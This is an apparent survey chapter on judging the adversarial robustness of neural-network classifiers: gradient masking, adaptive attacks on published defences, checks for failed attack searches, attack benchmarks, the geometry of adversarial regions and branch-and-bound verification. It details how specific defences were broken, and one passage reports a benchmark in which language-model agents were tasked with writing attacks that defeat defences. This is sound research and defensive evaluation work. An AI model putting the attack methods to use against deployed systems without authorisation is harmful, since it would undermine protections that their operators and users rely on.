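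Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of repeated calculation. The gradient through such a chain is a product with one factor per stage, so a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10^−30 and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10^30. Neither value is much use for guiding an attack. PixelDefend, which cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, has a chain of this kind. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell to 9% when an attack used a substitute for the cleaning stage in the gradient calculation.

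Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. None had a proof of robustness, but each was presented as able to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and their claimed robustness held up.

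Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Adversarial training has not been broken, but it scales poorly to larger networks, doesn't carry over to other kinds of perturbation and lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Checks on a failed attack

Some failed searches can be recognised from the accuracy figure alone. A competent attack can never raise accuracy, because the unperturbed image is in the ball. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini ran the attack that came with a defence published at a top security conference, and accuracy rose from 92% to 100% on the images he used. He then changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

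Detecting less obvious failures requires comparing the search with a second one. Carlini and colleagues collected such comparisons in their 2019 checklist, and four of them are useful in almost any evaluation.

A tester should first double the number of steps and add random restarts. The checklist recommends at least ten random starting points. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one evaluation needed a million. If accuracy drops under the longer search, the original search had not finished and the accuracy it measured was too high. If accuracy stays the same, the search has converged, but it may have done so in the wrong place, like a search that starts at the centre of the flat-margin example.

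Next, the tester removes the limit on the radius. Accuracy should fall to zero, since the attack can turn the image into a picture of something else. Even at ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the classifier still labels some images correctly under an unlimited attack, the attack is at fault. The attack's success rate should also rise with ε, because each larger ball contains the smaller ones.

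The third comparison is with attacks that don't use gradients. An attacker who has the gradient knows strictly more than one who doesn't, so the gradient attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, the network is probably masking its gradients. A clear example is the CIFAR-10 network on which Square Attack found more failures than targeted APGD. Even random sampling is worth trying, since 100,000 random points should not include a counterexample that a gradient attack missed. Testers should compare results image by image, because two attacks can leave the same average accuracy while breaking different images. The comparison is less informative for networks that make random choices, because the randomness also defeats most gradient-free attacks.

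Finally, the tester makes adversarial examples on a similar, undefended network and tries them on the defended one. These transferred examples should fool the defended network less often than a direct attack does. On the adversarially trained version of the thermometer network, accuracy was 80% under the direct attack but 67% on transferred examples, which showed that the direct attack was missing counterexamples. The attack with the smooth substitute later reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

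A network can pass all four checks and still have a counterexample. Suppose we add the first coordinate, x₁, to the margin of the flat-margin network in ten dimensions. The margin now slopes gently across the box, ranging from 0.9 to 1.1 outside the dip. A gradient attack moves to the side where x₁ = −0.1 and settles there, so extra steps change nothing. With no limit on the radius, it continues to x₁ = −1, where the margin reaches zero. Gradient-free and transferred attacks also find nothing inside the box unless they land near the dip. The dip is still there, with a margin of about −0.93 at its centre. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on their list.

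### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no defences came with a test against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether the change had helped. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures, using only well-known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

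One of the thirteen defences was k-winners-take-all, in which each hidden layer keeps only its largest values. This breaks the loss into small plateaus with jumps between them, so each gradient applies to only one plateau. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it in 100 steps, at each step averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image. The attack reduced the accuracy of a network that combined this defence with adversarial training from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

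That attack can take two million gradients per image, or four million passes. This is more than 400 times what AutoAttack uses on an image it cannot break. The defence also left the network weaker than adversarial training alone would have. If the attack used in training cannot find the counterexamples, the network never learns to resist them.

Other evaluations failed because the attack maximised the wrong quantity. One defence gave each class its own detector and chose the class whose detector scored highest. Its developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the wrong classes score 2 and 1. Adding 10 to every score raises the attack's objective from 2 to 12, but the correct class still scores highest. Even a perfect search could therefore maximise this objective without causing an error. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong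 class at a time, raising its score relative to the highest score. Accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

They stopped at 37% accuracy and explained why they doubted that a better attack would lower it much further. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and the attack was also simple, which left less room for programming errors. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They acknowledged that this was a judgement based on evidence, not a proof.

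The paper concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. If so, the reliability of a robustness figure depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, which readers have little way to judge.

### Testing the attack itself

A more direct approach is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues alter the defended network so that a counterexample certainly exists, then run the original attack on it. For each test image, they:

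1. sample some points well inside the ball and one or more points on its boundary;
2. run all these points through every layer of the network except the last;
3. train a new last layer with two classes, which must separate the inner points from the boundary points without a single error;
4. attack the resulting network, starting from the original image.

Each boundary point is now a counterexample by construction. If no last layer can separate the points, the test skips that image. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds a counterexample, and 0.95 is the pass mark. SoundnessBench, a set of test networks for verifiers, also plants counterexamples, but they are designed so that attacks miss them.

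The published evaluations of eleven of the thirteen defences failed. Two of these eleven defences were still unbroken. The attack on one of them scored 0.04, missing the planted counterexample on 96% of the images, because a programming error let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and increased the steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector that the original attack had ignored. A new attack that took it into account reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

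The test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label instead of the correct one, so it corrected some misclassifications. The test cannot detect this error because its two-class network always predicts the correct label before the attack. In the other, the planted counterexamples were too easy to find, and random sampling found them more than 75% of the time.

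The tester can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted points, which leaves a smaller region to find. On one defence, this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while a stronger attack still succeeded every time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then compares the attack with random sampling that uses about as many queries. If random sampling does nearly as well, the test was too easy to be very informative.

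A good score shows the attack can find the planted counterexamples, but the network's own counterexamples may be harder to find. On the sloping version of the flat-margin network, the new last layer could separate the points by x₁. The attack would then pass the test by following the slope but still miss the dip.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead monitors the attack for six known faults while it runs.

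| Fault | Warning sign | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or calculating it produces an error | Use a smooth substitute in the gradient calculation |
| Erratic gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over random points or choices |
| Discarded success | The final point is not a counterexample, but an earlier one was | Return the best point found |
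| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong network | The example fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence |
| Search stuck | An attack with no limit on the radius fails | Change the loss |

The versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had fooled the network. On a k-winners-take-all network, this discarded a counterexample for 23% of the images.

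Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences with known evaluation errors, using 100 test images for each. At least one indicator gave a warning in every case. The suggested fixes to the evaluations then reduced measured accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The simplest fix increased the number of PGD steps in one evaluation from 10 to 100, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. No indicator gave a warning on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy.

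The k-winners-take-all network kept 9% accuracy after the repairs, and two indicators still showed a problem. The warning was justified, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of networks with the same defence to 0.16% or lower by averaging over ten times as many points.

The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. It gave a warning on all six of the more recent robust networks that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. But an unlimited search can get stuck far from the image for reasons unrelated to the small ball around it. Xie and colleagues later ran many attacks on leading CIFAR-10 networks, which lowered accuracy only slightly below AutoAttack's figures. If the six networks are similar to these, their published figures may be nearly right despite the warning.

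Pintor and colleagues also state that a stronger attack could still succeed against a network that triggers none of the six indicators. The sloping flat-margin network would trigger none of them.

### Comparing attacks and automating them

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they often give the attacks different amounts of computation or use faulty implementations of the older ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the same computation limit. Its software stops each attack after a fixed total of forward and backward passes and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found by then.

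The score measures how close an attack comes to the best result that all of them achieved together. For each image, the benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. It then plots accuracy against ε, once for this combined result and once for the attack under test, up to the ε at which the combined result reaches zero. A better attack has less area under its curve. If ρ is the accuracy on unperturbed images and ε₀ is the end of the range, the score is

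(ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the combined result).

With ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, an attack that never succeeds has an area of 0.09 and scores 0. If the combined area is 0.03 and an attack's area is 0.045, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75. The benchmark averages this score over several networks, so an attack can't rank highly by doing well on just one of them.

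Only a few attacks did better than the rest. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the researchers found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from running properly. A tester should therefore report which library an attack came from as well as its name. A perfect score of 1 means only that the attack matched the best of the group, so a counterexample that every attack misses does not affect the score.

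Researchers can now test Tramèr and colleagues' claim that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a description of a defence and its code, and asked them to produce adversarial images that broke it. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 whose defences they could get running, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

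An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. The best agent on the research defences succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving the agents a published paper explaining how to break the defence made little difference, which suggests that they struggled to turn an idea into working code for an untidy research project.

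These results date from March 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so 21% is a poor guide to what they can do now. The results did show, however, that software could design some successful attacks without help. But if an agent fails to break a defence, the tester still doesn't know whether the defence is robust or the agent missed the right attack.

### When a failed search supports a conclusion

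A failed search can support a conclusion about a whole region if the points it tried are known to represent the rest of that region. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, give three conditions under which this holds. They study text classifiers, where the attacker tries to rewrite a sentence without changing its meaning and a second language model measures how much the meaning has changed. The conditions apply to a simplified model in which the margin changes linearly with small changes to the sentence.

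Let r be the largest distance the attacker may move, and s the most the margin can fall per unit of distance. In the linear model, the margin can fall by at most rs. The first condition is that every point within r − g of the original has a candidate within g of it. The best candidate then lowers the margin by at least (r − 2g)s, so if no candidate changes the label, no point within r − 2g of the original can change it. With r = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a failed search rules out label changes up to a distance of 0.08.

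Random sampling can provide such a cover with high probability, as long as it has some minimum chance of landing in every part of the region. The number of samples needed grows roughly as (1/g)^q, where q is the number of dimensions, so random sampling is as impractical in high dimensions as the grids described earlier. Some of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's experiments used 128 dimensions. The sampling result does not apply to a program that draws from a fixed list of paraphrases.

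A search along one direction needs far fewer candidates. In the linear model, the tester can use the gradient to calculate the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If every distance from 0 to r along that direction is within g of a candidate, the best candidate lowers the margin by at least (r − g)s. For g = r/10, five evenly spaced candidates are enough in any number of dimensions.

This saving is possible only if the margin is close to linear. On the two-input network from the previous section, the linear model at the starting point predicts a lowest margin of 0.2 in the box, but the box contains counterexamples. At the centre of the original flat-margin network, the linear model predicts no change in the margin. Any of the three conditions can prove something about a real network only if the tester also has a proven limit on how far the margin departs from the linear model; otherwise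 the result is still heuristic verification.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a bound that needs no such assumption. If a search fails on each of 300 independently drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on fewer than 1% of inputs from that source. The bound applies only to that search procedure, and a different search might succeed on many more.

They therefore advise researchers to describe the search when reporting a failed attack, and not to present the failure as evidence of robustness against every possible attacker. For an image classifier, that means giving the attack and its implementation, the loss, the step size, the numbers of steps and restarts, the norm and ε. A reader who knows that a tester ran PGD from 1,000 random starts, and not just the resulting robust accuracy, can calculate that the attack would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding the dip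 in the ten-dimensional flat-margin network.

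## How large adversarial regions are and where they lie

PGD almost never finds the small dip in the ten-dimensional flat-margin network. Whether trained networks have faults like this depends on the shape of their adversarial regions, and researchers have disagreed about that shape since 2013.

### Pockets or broad regions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and described them as rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. They compared search with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, their search found a counterexample for every training image, with an average change of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 fooled the network on none of the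 images, and noise with σ = 0.3 fooled it on 5%.

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2014) suggested that counterexamples might be spread through the input space like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A randomly chosen real number is almost surely irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange arrangement. The analogy also can't hold exactly for a network whose margin is continuous. For example, if the margin is −0.1 at some point and changes by at most 100 per unit of distance, the network fails everywhere within 0.001 of that point. Each such counterexample therefore lies in a region with some volume, however small.

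Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial regions are broad. If the margin is roughly linear, any direction closely enough aligned with the gradient leads to a counterexample, and the exact endpoint hardly matters. When they moved an image of a 4 along the fast gradient sign direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

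Broad regions would also explain why an example made for one network often fools another, which would be surprising if each network's adversarial examples lay in their own tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

However, real networks are not linear over these distances. Many consist of linear pieces joined at their edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space. An image and its adversarial example lay on different pieces, and a line in the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than one in a random direction. An adversarial region can still be broad even if its boundary has many small bends.

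### Tiny volume at a short distance

A region can be broad and still be almost impossible to hit at random. In the simplest case, the boundary is flat and lies at a distance a from the image, and every point beyond it is a counterexample. The counterexamples then fill an infinitely large half-space.

Gaussian noise crosses the boundary only if its component straight towards the boundary exceeds a. That component has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of inputs, so

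error rate = Φ(−a/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, the nearest error is 2.33σ = 0.233 away. The typical length of a noise sample is σ√d, where d is the number of inputs. With three inputs this is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

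A random step of length 0.465, twice the distance to the boundary, crosses it only if at least half of the step's length points straight at the boundary. A random direction typically has only 1/55 of its length along any given line. The directions that cross the boundary form a cap on a sphere. According to a bound in *Graph-based Nearest Neighbor Search* (2019), a cap that starts at a fraction γ of the radius from the centre covers at most about (1 − γ²)^(d/2) of the sphere. With γ = 0.5 and d = 3,072, this is 0.75^1,536, or about 10^−192, so the probability that the step crosses the boundary is below 10^−190.

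The same thing happens under the maximum norm. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, one gradient-sign step lowered the margin by 4.8. If the margin starts at 2.4, that step finds a counterexample. Yet counterexamples fill less than 10^−165 of the box, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms.

The dip in the ten-dimensional flat-margin network fills 10^−10 of its box, a far larger fraction than the adversarial region fills in the linear example, yet gradient attacks nearly always miss it. The success of random sampling depends on the region's volume, while the success of a gradient attack depends on how much of the ball slopes towards the region. In the linear example, all of the ball slopes towards it.

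### How closely real networks follow the half-space

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the errors filled a half-space, the nearest one would be 2.33σ away, and for most images the measured distance was close to this. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. But PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

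The formula can give a reasonable estimate of the distance to one error region when another region is much closer. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any class found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the predicted distance, where the network answered "indri", a kind of lemur.

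The distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error has an upper limit that holds for error sets of any shape. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the 1% example with σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.233. A half-space reaches this limit exactly, so no other error set with the same error rate lies farther from the typical noisy copy. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit.

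This gives testers a check that needs no gradients. Several published defences that worked only by masking gradients did no better than an ordinary network on noisy images. The check can also mislead, because adversarial training made an MNIST network more robust to small perturbations without making it better at handling noise. The result also only limits how far away errors can be, so a low error rate in noise doesn't show that they are distant. For example, the dip in the flat-margin network is only 0.06 from the centre of the box, but noise almost never lands in it.

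### Errors too rare to sample

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which every data point has a known correct label. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network must decide which sphere each point is on.

A network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then classified 20 million new ones without an error. The researchers then ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere, returning to the sphere after every step so that each point they tried was valid data. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

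They also proved that, for any classifier on this task that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 for one error in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit.

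High dimension alone does not force a network to have counterexamples. A simpler network for the same task outputs a weighted sum of 500 squared values, and it makes no errors on either sphere if and only if every weight lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 weights were in this range. After training on one million points, 325 were outside it, although 20 million test points again revealed no errors. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10^−20, which is too low for any practical amount of random sampling to find an error, but checking the weights against the range proves that errors exist.

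When they repeated the two-layer experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors. They noted that some might still exist.

The limit depends on the data being spread evenly over a sphere, and images are not. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that covers 1% of the data but is on average 6.59 away from a data point. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the data did not require them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

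### Counting directions

One way to measure the breadth of an adversarial region is to count the mutually perpendicular directions that lead into it from a given image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues derived the largest possible count for a linear model. If the boundary is at distance a and steps have length ε, a direction succeeds when the cosine of its angle to the steepest direction is at least a/ε. The squares of these cosines sum to at most 1 over any set of perpendicular directions, so at most (ε/a)² of them can succeed. The researchers also showed how to construct that many, rounded down to a whole number and capped at the number of inputs. For example, when the step length is five times the distance to the boundary, the maximum is 25 directions.

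They used this construction on real networks and counted the directions that worked.

| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the first | Random mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The mixtures are random full-length steps within the space that the successful directions span. Their high success rates are hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial regions are isolated pockets.

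The counts are often described as the dimension of the adversarial region, which can be misleading because a region with any volume has as many dimensions as the input, 784 for MNIST. The counts also depend on the radius. In the linear model, halving the radius cuts the count to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18. At smaller radii, their networks would probably have had far fewer successful directions.

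The same geometry shows how much farther a search must go to find a counterexample if it changes the image in only a few directions. According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), the projection of the gradient onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space typically has about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. With 48 random directions out of 3,072, this fraction is one eighth, so in the linear model the nearest counterexample within the subspace is eight times as far away as the nearest one overall. Along a single random line, it is typically about 55 times as far away.

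### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures how quickly the number of data points near an input grows with distance. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly chosen data point lies within distance r of the input. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r approaches zero. For data spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, F(r) grows as r^m and the LID is m.

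The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_k)).

Four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give an LID of about 3.5. Four at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0 give about 23, because the nearest points are all at almost the same distance, with hardly any closer in.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Natural images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and an attack that can change every pixel usually moves the image slightly off its surface. Its nearest neighbours may then come from several surfaces. They calculated LID in every layer of the network, using as few as 20 neighbours in a random batch of 100 images, and trained a detector on the results. The detector generally outperformed several earlier ones on five attacks and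 three datasets.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) then changed the attack settings. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that determines how far past the boundary it pushes the example. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89.17% of examples at a setting of 0 but only 43.18% at 20, even though they had trained it on examples with the same setting. An attack that also limits the sum of the pixel changes reduced detection to 42.92% at a setting of 0. Training on a mixture of settings made the detector worse, and it caught fewer than 45% of examples from every attack.

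They also tried examples made on a different network. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to interpret because most of these examples didn't fool the target network. On MNIST, at the highest confidence setting, the second attack reduced the target network's accuracy to less than 2%, and the detector caught only about 31% of the examples.

LID therefore varied with where in the region the attack stopped. It is calculated from neighbours that are ordinary training images, so it describes how the training data lie around a counterexample and gives little information about how far the surrounding region of counterexamples extends.

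### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj measure how much of the ball's surface an attack must be allowed to search to find a counterexample. Under the Euclidean norm, they choose a random direction and allow only perturbations of length ε within a given angle of it. Adversarial sparsity is the smallest angle at which the allowed perturbations include a counterexample, averaged over random directions. It ranges from 0 to π radians, and a larger value means that counterexamples are harder to find.

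They estimate it as follows:

1. Choose a random direction and start with a range of possible angles from 0 to π.
2. Run PGD with the middle angle of the range as the limit. After each step, rotate the perturbation back if it has gone beyond that angle.
3. If PGD succeeds, keep the lower half of the range. If it fails, keep the upper half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the results over 100 random directions.

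With ten halvings and 20 PGD steps each time, this takes 20,000 steps per image. On a small network it took a few seconds, less time than the default Auto-PGD attack takes on an image it can't break.

Under the maximum norm, the method starts at a random corner of the box and puts the input values in a random order. Sparsity is then the number of values, taken in that order, that the attack must be free to change. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 under the Euclidean norm and ε = 8/255 under the maximum norm.

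| Network | Survives attack, Euclidean | Sparsity, radians | Survives attack, maximum norm | Sparsity, input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.19% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.83% | 202 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained with extra images | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.91% | 213 |

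For the half-space, sparsity is close to arcsin(a/ε) in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one. A sparsity of 0.180 then corresponds to a boundary at distance 0.09, and 0.553 to one at 0.26. By the cap bound, counterexamples would cover less than about 10^−21 of the sphere in the first case and 10^−215 in the second.

All the adversarially trained networks in Olivier and Raj's comparison had a Euclidean sparsity above 0.5, but those with higher robust accuracy did not reliably have higher sparsity. Under the maximum norm, they often had lower sparsity. For example, the larger network in the third row withstood attack on 65.83% of images and had a sparsity of 202, while the smaller one in the second row withstood attack on 47.19% and had a sparsity of 277.

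The average includes only images on which the attack succeeds, so this result doesn't mean that the larger network has more counterexamples around a typical image. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first eliminates the counterexamples around images that have the fewest. Those images then drop out of the average, leaving the images with many counterexamples.

Sparsity can also show partial protection that robust accuracy does not. Compressing images as JPEG files before classifying them left robust accuracy at 0% but raised sparsity under the maximum norm from 56.8 to 80.9. Compression gave no improvement under the Euclidean norm.

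Sparsity reflects the number of counterexamples only if they are spread fairly evenly. For example, a network might fail at every corner of the box where one particular input number is raised, which is half of all corners. From any other corner, the attack goes through about 1,536 other numbers on average before reaching that one in its random order. The overall sparsity is then about 768, far higher than for any network in the table, even though half of all corners are counterexamples.

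The measure also leaves out counterexamples inside the ball. For one adversarially trained network, sparsity peaked at the radius used in training and was lower at slightly smaller radii. Olivier and Raj attribute this to training having removed counterexamples from the surface of the ball, but not from its interior, for some images. Each estimate also relies on PGD, so a region that PGD can't reach makes a network look more robust than it is.

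### Perceptual manifolds

In work from March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues study all the images that a network recognises as a given class, rather than individual balls. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which it assigns a "cat" probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the "cat" probability until it passes 0.9.

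They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio counts how many directions the samples vary in. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal directions. Three equal variances and any number of zeros give 3, while variances of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.6. The second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. It underestimates the dimension unless there are an enormous number of samples, so the researchers treat its results as lower bounds.

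For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. It means that the network confidently classifies as cats exponentially many images that no person would call cats.

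They offer this as an explanation for adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including photographs of other things. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to a d-dimensional flat set in D-dimensional image space is about (D − d)/6, plus a term for the set's limited size. On CIFAR-10, a 20-dimensional set would be at a squared distance of at least 509 from a random image, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. For a set that extends in all 3,072 directions, they calculated a squared distance of about 50.

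Measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 networks fitted this explanation. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and farther from random noise. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and most samples from their manifolds still looked like noise. A few samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

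However, the two patterns are not independent evidence. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the samples remain almost identical to their starting points and the ratio stays high. A figure of 3,060 may therefore mean mainly that almost any noise image is close to a "cat" region.

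The 0.9 threshold could also account for some of the drop in dimension, because it is stricter for robust networks. They usually assign a probability of 0.6 to 0.7 to the correct class of a test image, while ordinary networks often assign 0.95 or more.

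## Comparing the search with exact verification

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over a whole box of inputs. If that bound is above zero, the box contains no counterexample. Running a verifier and an attack on the same images shows how many failures the attack missed.

### Bounding, relaxing and splitting

Most networks in verification studies consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the margin is linear and its lowest value over a box is easy to calculate. The calculation becomes difficult when units are unstable, meaning they are on for some inputs in the box and off for others.

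The leading complete verifiers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Bound the input to every unit from below and above. A unit whose lower limit is at least 0 is always on, and one whose upper limit is at most 0 is always off. The verifier treats the rest as unstable.
2. Relax each unstable unit by replacing it with two straight lines that enclose its possible outputs.
3. Use these lines to calculate a lower limit on the margin. If it is above zero, the box is proved.
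4. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by cutting the box or by taking one unstable unit as on in one part and off in the other. Repeat the steps on each part.

The property holds if every part ends with a positive limit, and fails if any part contains a counterexample.

If a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, the relaxation is

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

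where the verifier may choose any a from 0 to 1.

A network with one input is enough to illustrate all the steps. Let the input x range from −1 to 1, let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and let the margin be 1.2 − 2h₁ + 4h₂. The lowest margin is 0.2, at x = 0.5. This is positive, so the network is robust over this range.

| Step | What the verifier uses | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|
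| Bounds alone | h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ 0 | −0.8 |
| Relaxation | h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≥ (x − 0.5)/4 | −0.3 |
| Split, first unit off (x ≤ 0) | h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0 | 1.2 |
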